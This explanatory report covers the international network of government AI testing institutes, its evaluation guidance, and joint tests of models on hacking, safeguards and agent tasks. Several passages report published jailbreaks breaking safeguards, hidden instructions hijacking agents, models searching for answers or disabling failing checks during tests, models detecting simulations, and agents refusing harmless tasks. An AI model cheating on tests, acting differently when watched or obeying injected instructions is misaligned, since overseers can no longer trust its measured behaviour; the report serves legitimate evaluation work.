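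Others want Britain to depend less on American models. The Commons science committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. In the Lords debate in June, Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposed a British model that he thought would cost millions of pounds, not billions of dollars. Such a model might keep some public services running through another American cut-off, but it would not help British testers find out what the latest American models can do.

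## The international network of institutes

The Network is a forum where government testers compare methods, write guidance and sometimes test a model together. It has no treaty, no power over its members and no right of access to companies' models, so it could not have got Britain access to Mythos 5.1. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published just before the Network's first meeting, described it as a gathering of different bodies and not yet a body itself, which is still accurate.

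The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. These ten founded it in November 2024, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same members in July 2026. China is not a member. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, although both signed the statement that led to the Network. Kenya, a founding member, had not signed that statement.

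### From Seoul to San Francisco

On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They announced a "shared ambition" to develop a network and wanted their technical methods to be compatible. Their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models' abilities and risks, monitoring harmful incidents, exchanging tests and data, and setting up shared technical resources. Because the statement uses qualifiers like "may" and "as appropriate" throughout, a government could do very little of this and still comply.

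Six months later the institutes met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) with a joint mission statement. It has four areas of work:

- Research: study the risks and abilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: develop common best practices, perhaps through joint tests and by sharing results from national ones.
- Guidance: find shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results.
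- Inclusion: share information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

The institutes promised to do this "in line with our mandates". A government could therefore change its part in the Network by rewriting its institute's mandate, as the United States did seven months later.

The meeting covered model testing, risk assessment and synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound, video and text). Members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The funding announced there was for work on synthetic content, which criminals use for fraud and sexual abuse material. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists the pledges.

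| Source | Pledge |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8m for one fiscal year, partly for other AI work in poorer countries |
| Knight Foundation | $3m |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year for four years |
| Australia's science agency | $1.42m a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1m |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The official total of "more than $11 million" counts one year of the Korean and Australian funding. Including all four years of Korean funding brings it to almost $17 million. None of this money was a budget for the Network itself. USAID's contribution, the largest for that first year, may never have reached researchers because the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025. The guidance the Network published in 2026 does not mention synthetic content.

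### Who runs it

The American institute was the Network's first chair. In early December 2025 it hosted the members in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. There they confirmed the new name and made Britain "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator's job only loosely, as helping to shape work on rigorous measurement. The British institute has since written of its role "in 2026", so the post may rotate, but the members have not announced a successor or published any voting rules.

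The United States remains a member of the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives CAISI's aims there as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", and says CAISI will also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". This language is unusually frank for a scientific forum, though other members presumably pursue their own interests too.

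CAISI's main influence now seems to come from drafting. In early 2026 it released a draft guide to automated testing for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's July 2026 document builds on that draft and cites it about ten times. It is less clear how active CAISI has been since then. NIST's list of the institute's news includes the Network's February text but not the July document.

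The United States has a practical reason to stay in the Network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the Network gives American officials direct access to the EU AI Office while the Office works out rules that mostly affect American companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If the Office accepted the Network's methods as sufficient, companies could meet this requirement with techniques that NIST had largely written, which would fit the American institute's mandate well.

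### The consensus of February 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions that the Network published on 13 February 2026. The Network agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, let that purpose guide how they try to draw out a model's abilities, and report their methods so that others can repeat the test. They should also check the quality of results, report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. Finally, they should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in one language may fail in another.

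Members could not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

Individual members have since taken up three of these. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's institute argued for openness about aims and methods but would withhold jailbreaks and sensitive data on weapons or hacking. France's institute recommended first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with tests that need few resources to see whether more demanding ones are worthwhile. These are national papers, so they do not commit the other members.

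### The guidance of July 2026

The Network, whose new name is abbreviated to NAAIMES, finished its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), for a meeting in Seoul in July. The document is meant for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models. It covers automated evaluations, in which software marks the answers, mainly those that use questions someone else has already written to measure a model's ability. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Most of the best-known work of the British and American institutes is therefore outside its scope. The Network started with automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them too.

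An evaluator should first define the ability of interest, such as answering graduate-level science questions, before looking through public benchmarks. The Network recommends reading some of a benchmark's questions as well as its description. It also warns against "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. The school mathematics test in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 looks saturated, since every model got nearly full marks. Evaluators should also consider whether a model might have seen the questions in training, and look for a human baseline, because a score of 10% can be strong on one test and poor on another.

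Automation may gradually shift evaluators toward testing abilities that software can easily mark and away from those they care about. When a language model does the marking, people should also mark a representative sample to check that their marks agree with the model's.

To make results comparable, the Network says the same grader should assess every model's answers against the same criteria, but the prompts and settings do not always need to be identical. If the aim is to find out the most each model can do, each should get a prompt that suits it. Two institutes could therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

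The number of attempts is an easy way to get such a difference. Many tests use a measure called pass@k, under which a model passes a question if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of passing is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of passing a test on each attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The Network wants evaluators to report whether they measured success on one attempt or over several, along with settings such as how long the model could reason before answering.

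The most specific advice is about elicitation. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may only have found a prompt that suits those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for informal experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final test. The evaluator should not look at the final set until the tuning is over.

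Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. An evaluator might use four for experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. If a model got half of those 46 right, its score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it reliably from a slightly better model. So the rule protects against inflated scores but makes small benchmarks much less informative. The Network accepts that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

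Evaluators should keep full logs of inputs and outputs, not just average scores, for both the tested model and any model that grades its answers. They should also record the tested model's version, the exact version of the test code, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran the model. The company matters because providers can run versions of the same model that perform differently. Evaluators should label each log as a trial run or the final test so that nobody confuses the two later.

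Logs also help evaluators catch cheating. A model may search for the answers online or switch off a software check that it is failing. It may also behave differently because it has detected signs of a test. Evaluators can search the logs for remarks about being tested, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. The Network refers readers to a joint paper on reading logs by the British and American institutes, a sign that their technical staff were still working together in 2026.

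Little of this would surprise an experienced tester. The document is more useful to newcomers, and as a basis for asking evaluators why they departed from it. Its largest gap is that the Network didn't explain how to interpret results, even though the 2024 mission statement gave this as the example of "guidance". Two governments could follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The Network also didn't specify which steps a poorly funded evaluator can skip, which is awkward because it expects many of its readers to be short of money.

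### The argument over "safety"

TIME reported that when the institutes first met, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that advancing AI as quickly as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do". The Center for AI Policy's *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* urged them to "reclaim safety as the focus" of international talks. The network removed "safety" from its name a year later.

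Critics can point to a sequence of events that began in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Axios (2025) reported the same week that Britain was about to drop "safety" from its institute's name, and the American institute dropped the word in June. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the Network had then done the same. Some weeks before that report, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argued that Britain was turning away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities.

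The official explanation is a "re-focus" on measurement that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A stronger defence is that members gave up the word "safety" but kept the United States involved. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that in March 2025 NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, yet the administration kept the United States in the Network. It advises Europeans to propose work on specific problems, such as cybersecurity or catastrophic risk, and avoid the "AI safety" label. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, still considers the Network one of the most tangible innovations to come from the AI summits.

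The defence is right about methods. Keeping the questions used for tuning separate from those used in the final test improves a test of biological weapons knowledge as much as a test of customer service. And without the United States, the network would have lost the member with the most influence over the leading developers.

The Network's stated purpose has changed along with its name. In 2024 the institutes wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm. By 2026 the stated purpose was to build trust and "support confident adoption", and members had not agreed that a test should begin with a theory of harm. The Network plans to work next on AI agents. Because agents can act on their own, they are harder to discuss without discussing danger, so what the Network writes about them will be better evidence of its priorities than its name is.

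### What analysts proposed

Before the San Francisco meeting, several groups published plans for the Network. Adan and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted more formal structures than CSIS did. In *Safer together*, the nonprofit Future Society compared ways to set up a secretariat.

| Subject | Proposals in 2024 | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Small staff from Britain and the US, plus one to three rotating members (Adan and colleagues); or rotating, fixed in one country, or inside the OECD or UN (*Safer together*) | An American chair, then a British coordinator |
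| Leadership | More say for members that contribute more (CSIS) | The best-equipped institute coordinates |
| Meetings | About every six months (CSIS) | November 2024, December 2025 and July 2026, plus one planned for India's AI summit in February 2026 |
| Priorities | A research agenda, then common testing methods (CSIS); evaluations, information sharing and companies' safety frameworks (Adan and colleagues) | An agenda on synthetic content, joint tests, guidance on automated testing |
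| Membership | Core, associate and observer tiers (Adan and colleagues); open to countries that can contribute (CSIS) | The same ten members, with no announced tiers |
| Money | Joint funding for a secretariat and working groups (Adan and colleagues) | Separate pledges for research |

The members have mostly taken the less formal option. *Safer together* warned that a secretariat based in one country could seem biased and that a rotating one could lose institutional knowledge at each handover. A coordinator without a separate staff may have both problems. Britain has enough staff to coordinate the network, but the work could stall if a later coordinator had fewer staff or a British government lost interest.

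Equal membership also has a drawback. Adan and colleagues expected a group of ten to settle for the lowest common denominator unless smaller working groups took on the harder projects. Guidance for beginners on basic automated tests fits that prediction fairly well. Tiered membership would have let the best-equipped institutes go further, but it would also have put Kenya, and Australia before it had an institute, in a lower tier. That might have been hard to explain in a network that had just promised inclusion.

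Adan and colleagues suggested giving China's government associate status, or giving observer status to particular Chinese scientists and research centres, but neither has happened. The Network also has no observer status for AI companies, though industry representatives attended the Seoul meeting.

The same paper advised against seeking access to unreleased models for the Network as a whole. Companies would be wary of sharing secrets with ten members that have different security standards, and one of those members can enforce a law against them. Companies cooperate with the British and American institutes partly because they operate in those countries, and the Network has no similar leverage over them. The events of 2026 support this advice, since even Britain, with its own agreements and long experience, could not count on access.

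Sharing findings would be easier than sharing models, but the Network has made little public progress on this either. Adan and colleagues proposed secure procedures like those that financial intelligence units use to exchange information, and *Safer together* proposed agreed channels for emergencies. Members have instead published advice on what evaluators might disclose. No published Network procedure specifies whom an institute should warn, or how quickly, if it finds that a widely used model could disable a power grid.

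## Joint tests and what they found

Institutes have published at least six joint tests since November 2024. The American and British institutes ran three together, and members of the Network ran the others. The tests show that institutes can work together, and that modest differences in method can change a model's score by almost ten percentage points. There is no public evidence that any of the tests changed a company's decision to release a model.

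| Date | Institutes | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US and Britain | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hacking, biology, software, safeguards |
| November 2024 | Network, led by the US, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, languages |
| December 2024 | US and Britain | OpenAI's o1 | Hacking, biology, software |
| February 2025 | Network, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
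| July 2025 | Network, led by Singapore and Britain | Unnamed models | AI agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| July 2026 | Britain and US | Kimi K3 | Hacking |

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave both institutes access to a new model for a limited time before its release. Each institute ran its own tasks, and the two helped each other with methods and with interpreting the results. They tried out their set-up on practice tasks, fixed problems that limited the model's performance, and then ran the full set.

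US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers hacking, biology, software development and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers all of these except safeguards. The table gives the main scores as percentages. "Best other" is the highest score among the older models that the institutes tested for comparison. For o1, these included the upgraded Claude.

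| Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Hacking, apprentice level (Britain) | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering (Britain) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning (Britain) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

OpenAI's o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by ten points on the American institute's hacking tasks but lost by ten on the British institute's. The choice of tasks could explain this. The American institute used Cybench, a set of puzzles from public hacking competitions, and o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that no other model had solved. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Only 13 of the 47 were at apprentice level, where a ten-point gap is little more than one task. Someone who saw only one institute's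 results could easily have ranked the two models too confidently.

Only the American institute published its results on biology. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, Claude mostly scored well below human experts. When testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

Both institutes routinely broke Claude's safeguards, and the American one used only published jailbreaks. Both institutes noted that companies differ on what counts as a harmful request, and so do countries, including their own two.

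The scores probably understate what the models could do. The testers had little time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. For the o1 tests, specialists from the NSA and CISA helped the American institute by reading records of the model's hacking attempts, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security advised the institute on biology.

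### Kimi K3

NIST lists only one joint test with Britain in 2026, of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so governments had a first estimate of the model's hacking ability a few days before its weights were due to be available for download. The institutes published one set of results without specifying who had run which test, whereas in 2024 each had published its own scores.

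The first test, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack that it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking the month before, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

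The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of ten.

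Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The result is much better evidence that the model can succeed at all than of how often it would. That matters because someone with their own copy can keep trying. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

But the simulated network had a deliberate way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected companies. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests, and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

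This assessment was of a Chinese model, like the others that CAISI published after the White House told it to stop. There may be more joint work that is not public. In October, the British institute was working with the US government and developers to assess the latest models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### The pilot of 2024

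In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their experts met every week to compare notes. According to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the aim was to learn how to test together, so it did not matter that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for the model.

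On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore scored 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes then exchanged code and logs and found that the scores differed because their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and because they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. This result is the best public evidence for sharing code as well as scores.

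The institutes chose different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Its F1 score combines how much of a model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

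Debugging would not remove this gap, because the British score is closer to what a casual user would get and the American score is closer to what a determined user could get.

The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the institute had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have worsened the model's performance in other languages.

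### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise tested whether safeguards still work when a user writes in a language other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes started with about 700 English prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated all or some of them into nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran these on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and native speakers at the institutes judged the responses. The American institute is not listed as a participant.

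The native speakers accepted 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's, but the published results do not identify which model was which. Scores in other languages were generally a little lower than in English, though within about 10–15%. Privacy was an exception, with both models protecting it less well in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaks drew unacceptable responses most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. In five languages, including Mandarin and Malay, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

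These figures are rough because they come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. The comparison between languages is more useful than the scores, since developers replaced both models long ago.

### Fraud, leaks and hacking by agents

In 2025 the Network turned to testing AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Network's largest exercise to date. Every member except the United States took part, though the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench.

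Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others tested whether instructions hidden in files or web pages could hijack the models. The rest were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password.

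The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These figures reflect skill as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Lack of skill can also make an agent look safe. The smaller model did eight points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of information. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, thought the model was just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at it.

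Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One complied with a request to invent an identity and apply for a Social Security number, but remarked that such simulations should be for legitimate purposes. A model that behaves badly because it has detected a simulation may or may not behave better in a real office.

Britain led the hacking tests. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks, changing one setting at a time to find out which settings affect the score.

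### Who does the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the Network's three exercises and found no published exercise after the agent test. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the agent test. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three.

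Kenya's part grew. In the language test its staff assessed answers in Kiswahili, and in the agent test they also wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, though Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. Canada was in a similar position, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of labour, and Kenya or Canada may have preferred it. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of an exercise.

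That would make exercises slower, and a small institute may reasonably prefer to spend its time on languages or local risks that nobody else covers. But it would be fairer, and it could also help catch errors. The fault in the pilot's mathematics scores came to light because three institutes had run the same test. When one institute runs nearly everything, a fault in its software can affect every language at once.

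### Why two institutes get different scores

Even with the same model and the same tasks, an evaluator must make many choices. One is the temperature, which sets how random a model's choice of words is. In the hacking part of the agent test, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 led one model to try more than twice as many different actions on the easier benchmark, but its average score fell by 39%. The change hardly affected the other model, probably because two further settings limited its randomness. Institutes that agree on a temperature therefore still need to compare those other settings.

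The number of attempts can affect scores just as much. On Cybench, o1 solved 34.5% of the tasks on an average attempt and 45% when given ten attempts at each task. In the agent test, about half the tasks in the easier benchmark were solved on some attempts but not on others. The British institute's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% in the November 2024 report to 46% in the December one, possibly because the number of attempts changed.

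Institutes also limit how long a model can work, usually by capping the number of tokens, the pieces of text that it reads and writes. Doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference in the agent test, because the models used the extra tokens unproductively. This does not hold for every test. In mid-2026 AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed both the measured ability of agents and how fast the most capable models seemed to be improving. The test of Kimi K3 allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

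Tools made a large difference in the 2024 biology tests but not in the 2025 hacking tests, where removing either of two programming tools had no significant effect. The agents could do much of the same work with the remaining tool. Changing the prompt also had little effect in the hacking tests, unlike in the pilot's reading test.

Some failures are the testers' fault. The instructions for one hacking task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. An institute that fixed such tasks before testing would report higher scores for the same model.

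Translation can change what a task tests. The Canadian institute found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright in Canada, where protection for Eliot's work ended in 2016. Translating an agent's tools is harder, because a tool can fail if a name is translated in the task but not in the tool.

Institutes often have another AI model grade the tested model's answers because it is quick and cheap. In the language test, the AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer rejected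 it.

Disagreement was higher in the agent test, at 15–41% depending on the grader and the language, and the AI graders were usually more lenient. An institute that relied only on AI graders would therefore tend to make models look safer. Human graders are an imperfect standard too, since they disagreed among themselves about, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

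An evaluator who records these choices, as the Network's guidance recommends, lets others work out why two scores differ.

### A worked example

A gap between two scores may also be due to chance. In a hypothetical example, two institutes each test the same model on 40 hacking tasks. The first finds that it solves 14 (35%), and the second finds that it solves 18 (45%).

The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the one that a very large number of similar tasks would give. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is:

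√(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 7.5 percentage points for the first institute and 7.9 for the second. If the institutes chose their tasks separately, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√(7.5² + 7.9²) ≈ 11 points

The 10-point gap is smaller than its standard error. The 95% range for the true difference runs from about −11 to +31 points, so the second institute's method might give lower scores in the long run. If the two methods were equally good at drawing out the model's ability, a gap of at least this size would occur more than a third of the time.

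Now suppose that both institutes used the same 40 tasks. Neither can then have had an easier set, and they can compare results task by task:

| | Second institute: solved | Second institute: not solved |
|---|---|---|
| First institute: solved | 13 | 1 |
| First institute: not solved | 5 | 21 |

The totals are still 14 and 18, but the results differ on only six tasks. For paired results like these, the standard error depends on the share of tasks that differ (6/40) and on the gap (0.10):

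√((6/40 − 0.10²) / 40) ≈ 0.06, or 6 points

The 95% range shrinks to between about −2 and +22 points. Each institute would need about 136 tasks to get the same precision if they used separate ones. The gap could still be chance, since six coin tosses split 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time. But the institutes now know which six tasks to look at, and they may find in the logs that one institute cut the model off too early.

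The 2024 tests provide real figures for a similar calculation, comparing two models instead of two institutes. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 scored 45% on Cybench, with a standard error of 8.0 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35%, with a standard error of 7.6 points. Because o1 solved every task that Claude solved and four more, pairing the results by task reduces the standard error of the difference from about 11 points to about 5. Even so, if the models were equally good, the four tasks on which they differed would all favour the same model one time in eight.

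Repeating each task reduces the role of luck in the results, but evaluators need more tasks to establish whether a result holds for hacking in general. NIST's later guidance, AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. This would help here because the standard error depends on whether they treat the 40 tasks as a sample from a wider set.

### Whether the tests affected releases

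The Network's pilot and language test could not have delayed a release, because the models were already public. Kimi K3 was also on the market when the institutes tested it, although its weights were not yet available. Only the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 might have delayed a release.

In both cases the institutes gave the company their first findings before the release and published findings four weeks after it for Claude and about two weeks after it for o1. They did not advise for or against release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against taking the results on Claude as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic released it although both institutes could get around the safeguards they tested. The release was not necessarily reckless, since testers could do the same with other models of the time and the institutes had not tested every protection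 that a company might use. OpenAI's safety document for o1 mentioned the institutes' tests but not their results.

The institutes may have had more influence on safeguards than on release dates. OpenAI says that working with them to attack its protections against biological misuse and test whole products for security flaws led to practical security improvements. It has an interest in presenting voluntary testing as a success, but it would also have little reason to ignore flaws the institutes found for free.

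Outsiders could judge this better if companies published, with each new model, what the institutes found, what the company fixed before release and what it did not fix. Delays are harder to trace, because a company can postpone a model without revealing that it had planned a release date.

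## How the institutes fit with the G7 and the OECD

While governments were setting up their AI safety institutes, the G7 and the OECD built an international system through which companies publish accounts of their own testing. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, sets political aims. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects companies' reports on how they manage AI risks, and the institutes test models. In 2026 the G7 began trying to connect these activities, but it has not yet produced a common method.

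Six of the Network's ten members belong to the G7: Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan and the United States. The other four are Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

### The Hiroshima Process

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, during its 2023 presidency of the group. On 30 October that year, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders published principles for organisations that develop advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct on how to apply them. Both have the same eleven points, called actions in the code.

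| Action | What developers should do | Link to an institute's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment | Model testing and red-teaming |
| 2 | Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | Testing of released models |
| 3 | Report publicly on what systems can and cannot do | Publication of test results |
| 4 | Share information and report incidents | Warnings about dangerous abilities |
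| 5 | Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Little |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Some security guidance |
| 7 | Help users identify AI-generated content | The Network's early research |
| 8 | Prioritise research that reduces risks | Research on test methods |
| 9 | Apply AI to problems such as climate change and health | None |
| 10 | Help develop international technical standards | Common test methods |
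| 11 | Protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

Action 1 of the code is the closest to what an institute does. It calls for internal and independent outside testing, and gives red-teaming as an example. Its list of dangers includes biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. But a company can hire a private evaluator to do the outside testing, and the code doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release.

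The G7 later became more interested in getting businesses to use AI. In their 2025 statement on AI, the G7 leaders wrote mostly about adoption by governments and small companies, and treated the Hiroshima Process as a way to build customers' trust. Meanwhile, the Process spread well beyond the G7, and by August 2026 its Friends Group of supporting governments included 69 countries and the EU, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

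### How companies report to the OECD

A voluntary code has little value if nobody can tell who follows it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor use of the code, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. The resulting questionnaire, called the reporting framework, opened in February 2025.

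The steps below follow the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

1. An organisation in an eligible country answers every question, which takes about three to four hours by the OECD's estimate. It attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no answers are missing and that any links work. They may ask for further information that they will not publish.
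3. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the Hiroshima Process's brand.
4. The organisation reports again at least once a year.

The OECD "will not assess or verify the substance" of what companies submit. It can remove an organisation from the list if it learns that the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Its staff don't look for such cases, so someone else, such as a journalist, a former employee or an institute, would have to find them. The OECD also warns that listing an organisation does not endorse it or certify that it complies with the code.

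The first version had seven groups of questions: identifying risks, managing them, public transparency, internal governance, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* links the group on identifying risks to Actions 1, 4, 6 and 10. Its questions cover how an organisation tests whether a system is ready to leave development, and whether independent experts help assess the risks. Other questions cover matters an institute would rarely see, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats.

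### The first year and the revision

The OECD published the first reports in April 2025. Nineteen organisations took part at the start, seven of them Japanese, and the total had reached 25 by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. That is slow growth for a project backed by the G7. But the first analysis included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025), so the framework had reached several of the companies that matter most to the institutes.

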